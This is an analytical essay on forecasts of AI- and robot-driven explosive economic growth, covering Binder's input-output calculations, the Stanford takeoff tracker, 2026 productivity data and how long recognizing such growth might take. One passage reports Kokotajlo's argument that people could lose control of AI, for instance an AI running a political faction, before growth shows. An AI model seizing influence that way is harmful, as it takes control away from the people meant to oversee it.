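The forecasts depend on the claim that economies grow slowly now because they lack workers. If capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%, the growth accounting formula implies that a country that adds 10% to its machines but no workers raises its output by only about 4%. The next 10% costs just as much and again adds only 4%, so investors soon stop. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, since there would be nobody to staff more factories.

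If robots could do everything workers do, they would be another kind of capital. Adding 10% to everything, robots included, would raise output by 10%, and the economy could use the extra output to build the next 10%. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines can produce copies of themselves. Trammell and Korinek reviewed many growth models and found that full automation of production would sharply raise growth in nearly all of them, even if people still did all the research. Full automation would also lower the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

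The new workers also have to be cheap. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, growth passes 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. From the price of computer hardware and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is in line with what Western countries have done. A robot needs a body too. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would earn back its price in six weeks.

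This does not mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks, because new robots need new factories, which need steel and power. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar accounted for this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they called a rough research note. They noted that American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories around the clock and managing them better would cut that to about one year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

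Davidson and Hadshar expected three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, using sensors to watch them and advising them in real time. They guessed that better instructions would double output per worker, better management would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce, together raising output about tenfold. Next, robots would run factories that make more robots. They thought the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, as production became cheaper. Finally, atomic-scale machines could multiply within days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

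Economic historians would disagree about which of these stages marked the start of robot-driven growth. Output might grow tenfold in the first stage, before any robot had built another robot. A historian of output would date the start to that stage, while a historian of automation would date it to the second. A historian of employment would have the most trouble choosing a date, because manual work would increase just before robots took it over.

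Counting robots would not show whether robot-driven growth had begun either. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates sales growth, in which people build more robots, from growth in which robots reproduce themselves. The number of robots would have to grow 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling every fifteen months, to match the human population by 2050, and ordinary factories could in principle achieve that. Robot factories could also stop needing people while robots were still rare.

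### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder tried to replace these rough estimates with detailed data. An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity aluminium smelters buy and how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

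One can use such a table to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything, with a method of the mathematician John von Neumann. If $100 of factories and robots can produce $60 a year of new factories and robots, after paying for materials, power and repairs, capital grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. Binder added the cost of robots and computers to the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. He got a rate of 0.56 if factories run as they do now, which doubles capital in about 15 months, and 0.79 if they run day and night, which doubles it in about ten and a half months.

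Binder assumed no new technology. Output would double every twenty months if people consumed half of it. A switch from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. In his article, Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly matter, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer version, the same rise lengthens the doubling time to just over two years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he lets the economy choose better production methods and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. A reader of the first part suggested that factories for advanced chips might not be able to double every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of all capital to hold back growth much, though he had not studied them closely.

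All of these rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of robots and the industries that supply them. To show how long it takes to get there, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts with a simple case in which investors put a share f of national income each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If that sector grows at a rate g and needs ν dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the old economy, and so doubles the total, after

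T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gν/f)

With g at 0.6 and ν at 3, the wait is about 4.5 years if f is 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, and about 12.5 years if f is only 0.1%. Binder gives about five and about twelve years. Mokyr's two sectors took 75 years to reach the same size because their growth rates were much closer.

In the case with little investment, the automated sector grows by more than 80% a year from the start, but it adds less than one percentage point to total growth in each of its first six years. It adds about three points in the eighth year and nine in the tenth. Someone tracking only total growth would see little change for about five years and would then have to revise their view of the economy within two or three years.

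Binder also modelled the transition for 71 industries while holding consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes far less of them than it would need. Energy is the slowest to grow of the essential industries, and he treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each multiple of its starting level.

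| Energy output | Equipment used as now | Equipment used day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With construction delays and some growth in consumption, he thinks four to five years is most plausible for the first doubling. If energy stands in for world output, both paths in the table are slow takeoffs by Christiano's definition, because each completes a doubling within four years while doublings still take more than a year. The first doubling takes 2.4 years if equipment is used day and night. If equipment is used as now, the first takes 4.3 years, slightly too long to qualify, but the second takes 1.9.

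Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Harley had the same difficulty with cotton, whose growth looks much slower at 1820s prices than at 1780s prices. A larger gap in the argument is that Binder starts from the day when machines can do all human work. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows rapid growth is possible but is little help in judging how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

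### Land then, labour now

Some people who forecast the effects of AI see a direct parallel with the estimates by Bouscasse and colleagues, in which England's economy grew quickly as it came to depend less on land. Workers today, like land then, can't be manufactured. If robots replaced workers as coal replaced firewood and horses, growth might speed up in the same way.

The parallel also suggests what to measure. For land, it was rent, which rose only modestly. The modern counterpart would be a fall in the labour share, measured only in the industries that make AI and robots and in all their suppliers. Suppose a factory sells a robot for $30,000, pays $3,000 of that in wages and spends $20,000 on parts, of which $12,000 goes to workers in mines, chip plants and trucking firms. Labour's share is 10% if only the factory's own wages are counted, but half once its suppliers' workers are included,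 and the factory cannot expand much faster than its suppliers can hire. Robot-driven growth requires that this combined share become small and that the automated sector grow to a large part of the economy.

The national labour share would be a slower indicator. As machines make goods cheaper, people may spend more of their income on services they want other people to perform. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that this would probably not keep the labour share high forever but would make it fall more slowly. Physical production could therefore multiply while the national labour share hardly changed.

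Crafts's figures for steam and the early spread of coal make it doubtful that steam freed England from the limits of its land, which weakens the parallel with robots. Escaping those limits also did not make England's growth unlimited, because labour then became the constraint. Something else could replace labour as the constraint. Binder thinks minerals are unlikely to do so, since mining is only about 1% of output, though cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

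The most serious objection is that people do many more kinds of work than land ever did. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that machines do badly "weak links", because a production process can go no faster than its slowest step. They estimate from American data that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of task, but growth in their simulations still accelerates very slowly. In an earlier draft, they found that further automation would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

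### The revolutions that left no mark

The economist Matt Clancy made a similar case in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2023. Clancy accepted that growth had accelerated greatly in the past. But he argued that electricity, chemicals and computers each transformed daily life without visibly changing American growth per person, which has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu replied that none of those technologies could replace human workers in general, so none removed the limit that population sets on growth, but that AI might.

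Clancy answered that firms had always automated work, from dock work to accounting, and had moved the workers to other jobs without growth accelerating. He explained this with a model in which technical progress requires many tasks. If machines take over half of them and the displaced people move to the other half, progress doubles in speed, however fast the machines are. If instead machines take over 1% of tasks each year while each remaining task needs 1% more work because new ideas become harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant.

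Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. If people must still do one task in twenty, he says, output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers. If machines do a share a of the work, output can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − a), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Clancy and Binder therefore disagree about how much work will resist automation and how fast that share will shrink, and we can't learn either from the history of steam or electricity.

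Clancy's evidence is also less decisive than the flat chart suggests. Crafts estimated that computers were contributing heavily to growth before 1990 while total growth slowed, so steady total growth can hide a large contribution from one technology. That supports Clancy's claim that an important technology may leave no visible mark on growth, but it weakens the inference that a stronger one would also leave none. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would run at ten times its usual rate for at least a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy gave a 10% to 20% chance.

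### What an observer in 1700 could have concluded

The forecasters discussed so far treat a rise in output as the event that matters. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the decisive moment, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster from AI, might come while world output is still on trend. For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to run a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market.

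His precedent was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity, and it did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. Someone who waited for output to speed up before worrying about European power would have been at least 150 years late.

A commenter disagreed about the figures, arguing that growth had plainly changed by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, which was already extraordinary. At even the lower rate, the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, but the usual estimates are closer to fifty times.

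Kokotajlo replied with estimates that world output grew 0.40% a year in the half-century to 1700, but also 0.47% in the half-century to 1350 and more than 0.1% in several earlier centuries. An observer could reasonably have attributed a fast century to recovery or chance, and would first have had reason to suspect a new regime in 1700. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which the American economy doubles in fifteen years and then in seven, and the observer suspects a new regime only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo suggested that if a crisis had depressed growth beforehand, respectable economists could still call the recovery a rebound until about the fifth year of the second doubling. By the end, he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supports his argument less than he had thought.

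Both papers give their observer more data than anyone had in 1700, because twentieth-century scholars compiled the papers' data series. Even around 1780, Price and Howlett disagreed about whether England's population was rising or falling. An observer in 1700 could still have seen from a map who held the ports.

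## 2025 and 2026: how soon robot-driven growth would be recognized, and what would be disputed

Observers in 2026 have monthly statistics on jobs, prices and electricity, and economists at Stanford University grade some of these series for signs of a new growth regime. Some of the questions historians argue about when dating Britain's Industrial Revolution already apply to these grades.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

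The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its Takeoff Tracker on June 10, 2026, and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It builds on work by William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computing and AI could push the economy across a boundary after which growth speeds up sharply. He proposed six signs:

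- Machines can easily take the place of workers.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
- Capital grows faster than output.
- Information capital, such as computers and software, gains in share.
- More and more productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the boundary was not near. In an earlier working paper with the same title (Nordhaus 2015), he had called the first sign the key question.

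The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps only the signs about productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It leaves out how easily machines replace workers and how much productivity the accounts miss, as too hard to measure regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because that could move either way. Machines may accumulate faster than output at first, but an economy that grows by copying machines should later get more output from each one.

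They added output growth, labour productivity, interest rates, energy and the "network-adjusted private capital share". This last measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product that remains after workers throughout its supply chain have been paid. A share of 100% would mean that machines make more machines with no paid labour at any stage.

The table gives the grades as of July 1, 2026.

| Indicator | Grade | What the series shows |
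|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively unusual |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | A long rise continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Highest network-adjusted share in any sector | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
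| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | A long rise continues |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near its average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |

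The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. An earlier version of its assessment had two strong grades, three mild and seven neutral, and since then only the interest rate grade has changed, from neutral to mild. Interest rates can rise without robots. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes how heavy investment in data centres pushes rates up, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

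The two network-adjusted shares come closest to measuring robot-driven growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares England's escape from land with a possible escape from labour. The essay calls labour's share in AI's supply chain the most uncertain variable, and its author knew of no serious attempt to estimate it. The lab's series for electronics covers part of that chain, and in it workers receive about as much of each dollar as before. Capital's share of national income gets a strong grade while this more direct measure stays flat, which suggests that something other than self-copying machines is raising the national share.

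### When a continuing trend counts as evidence

The economists grade an indicator by fitting a straight trend to its data from about 1997 to 2019 and measuring how far, and for how long, it usually deviates from that trend. They then simulate thousands of paths for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend and its usual deviations continue. If the indicator's average over the latest year is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated figures, it is strong evidence of a transformation. From the 80th to the 95th percentile the evidence is mild, and at the 20th or below it counts against a transformation.

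Even if nothing had changed, each indicator would therefore have a 5% chance of a strong grade and a 15% chance of a mild one. On average, twelve indicators would get about 0.6 strong grades and 1.8 mild ones by chance. The lab gave two strong grades and four mild ones. Twelve independent indicators would get six or more strong or mild grades by chance only about 2% of the time. But these indicators are not independent, since three concern computers and software. The lab also defines "nothing new" in an unusual way.

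In the simulations, the economists hold the trend flat at its 2010 level, so "nothing new" means that the indicator is still at that level. In an invented example, a share rises by 0.3 points a year, from 30% in 2010 to 32.7% in 2019 and 34.8% in 2026, and usually strays 1.5 points from its trend. The 2026 figure is 4.8 points above the 2010 level, more than three times the usual error, so it gets a strong grade. If the old trend were carried forward instead, the figure would get a neutral grade, because it falls exactly on that trend.

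Both of the lab's strong grades are of this kind. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research have kept rising along their pre-2019 trends.

The lab gives two reasons for using a flat baseline. First, a test against the earlier trend would count the end of a decline as a takeoff. If a share fell from 30% in 2010 to 27% in 2019 and then stopped falling, it would soon stand well above its old trend. With the flat baseline, the share has to climb back above 30% before the test registers a takeoff. Second, the lab regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself, because a rise that lasts long enough would eventually transform the economy.

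Historians of Britain face the same choice of baseline. Wrigley's estimates show coal use per head doubling about every fifty years for three centuries. A historian who compared later coal use with the level of the 1560s would find strong evidence of an industrial revolution from the seventeenth century onwards, which is roughly what Nef believed, but one who compared it with the continuing trend would never find a start.

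The flat baseline makes more sense if a transformation can begin slowly. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares England from 1600 to 1800 with the years from 1970 to 2022, when software spread and labour's share of income fell but the economy still depended on workers. If the slow phase belongs to the new regime, a test that uses it as the baseline will date the start too late. But both strong trends began long before the current kind of AI existed. The old trend carried forward is the better baseline for judging whether AI has changed the economy's course, and the lab could easily publish grades against both baselines.

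In the June version, the lab tracked progress toward "explosive economic growth driven by AI", while in the later one it looks for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The later standard depends on how large the Industrial Revolution was, and estimates of annual growth in British income per head between 1800 and 1830 range from 0.52% (Crafts) to 1.61% (Deane and Cole).

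### The latest productivity figures

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The consensus forecast was 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). In manufacturing, where robots that build robots would work, productivity rose only 0.3%.

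Productivity growth in a single quarter means little. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a May speech that growth was 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Newsroom America reported 1.4% for the second quarter in August, and by November the official figure was 2.1%. The four quarters average about 2.0%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%. That is faster than the 1.5% of 1973 to 1996 but well below the 2.9% of the years before.

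Productivity figures looked stronger early in 2026. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and that AI was beginning to show in the data. Part of that figure came from a revision in which statisticians took 403,000 jobs off the payroll count while GDP held up, raising measured output per worker. With roughly 160 million jobs in total, the revision added about a quarter of a point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab, but its tracker shows no break in labour productivity growth.

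The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's benefits did not yet show in the national totals. He changed his mind in March, after the figures were revised upward, and noted that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, had too. Furman had calculated productivity growth of 2.8% over one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six.

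By July Furman credited AI with a small part of productivity growth. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes his estimate that productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total. Productivity rose about 14% over that period, so AI's share would be less than a twentieth. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD disputes even that share. He calculates that growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP growth turned negative in 2026.

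At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects so far. They point out that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, so its causes probably did too. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, suggests that one cause was firms buying many kinds of automation to cope with rising costs. Using Kahn and Rich's method, his staff estimated a 25% chance that the United States was in a high-growth state in the first quarter of 2026. That is close to the San Francisco Fed's estimate for TFP a quarter earlier, which came from a similar model, and far below its estimate for labour productivity.

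Companies' own reports are more optimistic, as they were in 1984 and 1992. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs. Their revenue figures implied that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, but they believed the gains were much larger. In a trial with the tools of early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be as bad at judging their own speed.

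The timing argument seems the strongest of these. A technology can't have caused a rise that began before firms used it, though it may be keeping the rise going now. None of the figures is much evidence about robot-driven growth, because almost none has happened yet that the national totals could record.

### A robot sector inside the national total

In this illustration with invented numbers, robots and automated factories produce 0.1% of GDP in year 0, and their output doubles every year. Everything else grows by 2% a year. If GDP starts at 100, robot-made output rises from 6.4 in year 6 to 12.8 in year 7, while the rest rises from 112.5 to 114.8. Total output grows by 7.3%, from 118.9 to 127.6.

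If growth usually differs from its 2% trend by about two percentage points, an observer who waits for growth to rise twice that far above the trend needs to see 6%.

| Year | Robot-made output, multiple of its start | Total growth, robot prices constant | Total growth, robot prices falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 64 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
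| 7 | 128 | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 256 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 31.4% | 3.7% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 76.8% | 6.2% |

With constant prices, growth first exceeds 6% in year 7, after robot-made output has risen 128-fold. Averaging growth over all the years since the start gives no earlier signal, because the slow early years pull the average down and it also passes its own test only in year 7. Under Stanford's cutoffs, output growth would be graded mild in year 6 and strong in year 7. A starting share ten times smaller would delay the signal by only three years.

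Falling prices matter far more. In the last column, robot-made goods get 30% cheaper every year relative to everything else, and statisticians value each year's output at the previous year's prices. Robot-made output still doubles every year, but its share of spending grows by only about 37% a year. Total growth does not exceed 6% until year 13, when robots make 8,192 times as much as at the start. If prices halved every year, the sector's share of spending would never rise, and total growth would stay near 2% however long the doubling continued.

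Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might also work in factories for a while. The early years of his industrial explosion would then look much like an ordinary investment boom. The data-centre boom already has some of the same signs, since Carollo and colleagues find rising prices for memory chips and other inputs. Observers could therefore mistake the start of robot-driven growth for more of this boom, or the reverse.

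### Old disputes, new versions

Each of the main disputes about British growth has a counterpart here.

| Dispute | In Britain | With robots | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Cotton at 1780s or 1820s prices | Robots at early or late prices | Sharper |
| Coverage | Trades that left no records | AI services without a price | Milder for goods, sharper for services |
| Unit | Yorkshire or Britain | One region or the world | Sharper |
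| Definition | Output, income per head or jobs | Physical output or GDP | Sharper |
| Data vintage | New indices every few decades | Revisions within months or years | Milder |

Calico's relative price fell to about a fifth of its earlier level in 45 years, or by about 3.5% a year, and that was enough to cause decades of dispute between Harley and his critics. At 30% a year, the same fall would take less than five years. Statisticians in the United States now update their weights every year, which prevents the outdated weights that Harley found in Deane and Cole's index. But annual updates don't settle how much a thousandfold rise in a good's output should count when an extra unit has become nearly worthless.

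Forecasters already disagree because they put different numbers into the same calculation. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that reach very different estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity with the same formula. The formula multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. With invented inputs, 5% of work and a 15% saving give 0.75%, while 20% of work and a 30% saving give 6%. Binder objects that a forecast of about 1% over ten years, by a Nobel laureate he does not name, in effect holds AI at its 2023 abilities.

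Hoffmann could not count trades that left no records. Modern statisticians have records of nearly every industry, but they miss services that people get for free. If someone used to pay $100 for tax advice and now asks a free chatbot, GDP falls by $100 although the person still gets advice. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find a related problem in *Is Software Eating the World?*, which is that the accounts may not treat firms' spending on AI rented over the internet as investment, as they would a purchased machine. Nordhaus's sixth sign would have covered productivity that the accounts miss, but it is one of the signs the Stanford lab had to leave out. The lab plans to add a version later.

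Robots are easier to count than advice, except when a factory builds them for its own use. Those robots have no sale price, so national accountants usually value them at what they cost to make. If the factory's costs collapsed, the recorded output for each robot it made would fall too. This would matter more as robots did more of the work of making robots.

Industrialization differed across Britain's regions because coal, water and skills were in different places. A robot economy needs power, materials and permission, but hardly any local workers, so it could concentrate much further. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, construction would move to a neighbouring state, and that a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly would have four times the production of its rival. Neighbouring countries would notice such growth without a statistical test,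 but it might not show in world figures at first. A country that makes 2% of the world's output and grows by 50% adds only one percentage point to world growth, well within the usual variation.

The definition of the event is probably the hardest of the five to settle. Binder counts physical output, while the Stanford lab follows both GDP and energy. In the illustration with halving prices, an engineer who counts machines would date the onset to year 0, while an economist who follows GDP would never find one. Historians' dates for Britain differ by more than 200 years, but they all agree that growth eventually showed up in GDP. Others, including Kokotajlo in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, think output is the wrong thing to watch because people might lose control of AI before growth changes.

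Economists would also argue about the cause. Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, thinks AI doesn't fit neatly into more labour, more capital or higher TFP, though it is partly each of them, but growth accounts must still assign it to a category. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for the years after 1810 depended heavily on how their model treated land, and a similar choice about robots could change today's estimates as much.

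Revisions are the only source of dispute that should cause less trouble than it did in dating the Industrial Revolution. The growth estimate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% in three months, whereas historians took more than twenty years to cut their estimate of British industrial growth after 1800 from 4.4% to 3.0%. A revision of a point or two can decide whether productivity growth appears to have risen from 1.5% to 2.5%, but it would matter little if the economy were growing by 12%.

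### How long the lag would be

The main reason to expect quick recognition is the size of the shift. By the square-root rule, a lasting five-point rise in growth stands out from two-point noise within a year. In the illustration, growth passes the test in year 7, when total output has risen by 28%. On Broadberry and van Leeuwen's growth rates, British output roughly quadrupled between 1760 and the Great Exhibition of 1851. Robot-driven growth would therefore be recognized much sooner than the Industrial Revolution was, and after a much smaller rise in output.

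The data also come out faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its figure for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5, 36 days after the quarter ended. Observers could also count machines instead of relying on GDP. In Binder's transition, robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, and electricity generation doubles in about four years (about 19% a year). Electricity generation normally grows by a few percent a year at most, so the change would be plain after the first year. In the illustration, output of robot-made goods rises eightfold by year 3, four years before GDP growth passes the test.

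But data centres can raise electricity use without any robots, and a count of robots doesn't show whether people or machines built them. Labour's share along the robots' supply chain would show this, but the lab's series covers existing industries, and the detailed American tables that Binder used take years to compile.

The case for a long lag starts with slow adoption. Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that the least productive parts of an economy, such as government and universities, tend to grow as a share of it. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, slow approval would limit the number of new medicines. He adds that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year for long, for reasons nobody fully understands.

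How firms use AI now is evidence for this. In a speech published in February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that most businesses using AI were still experimenting and some had given up (Federal Reserve, 2026). Furman says that most companies hardly use AI, some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* includes surveys that give conflicting estimates of how many people use AI at work.

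Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If he is right, the square-root rule implies that it would take 64 years to have even odds of confirming the change from annual growth figures with noise of two points. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%, and a one-point shift would take 16 years to confirm at the same odds. Forecasters who expect a smaller change should therefore expect a longer dispute about whether it happened.

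Binder replies that slow adopters do not matter to his case, because a robot economy needs mines, power stations and machine shops, and can grow without waiting for universities or hospitals. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labour than like cars or railways. This seems right once machines can do nearly all industrial work. Until then, factories depend on the tasks that people still perform, and Cowen's bottlenecks apply to them as much as to drug approval. I expect the disagreement to show up in the growth rate of the automated sector, since a sector that doubles every two years instead of every year would need 16 years to pass the test in the illustration.

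Even a short lag in recognizing the growth would leave little time to respond. Growth passes the test in year 7, and three years later total output is 76% higher and growing by 31% a year. After 1851 Britain took about thirty years to double its output, which left time for commissions of inquiry.

Judgments about growth also affect people's money. At a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco in November 2026, technology executives described major productivity gains to the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, and the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit them (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). They may be right, but they also gain if the Fed believes them, because faster productivity growth is an argument for lower interest rates. Musalem, who calls himself an optimist about AI, thinks the risks of a miscalculation are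 too great to base interest rates on that hope, citing the Fed's mistake of the 1970s.

If governments adopted a tax that starts when growth passes some threshold, companies that now advertise their productivity gains would have a reason to deny them, and their economists could make a credible argument based on the rapidly falling price of robots.
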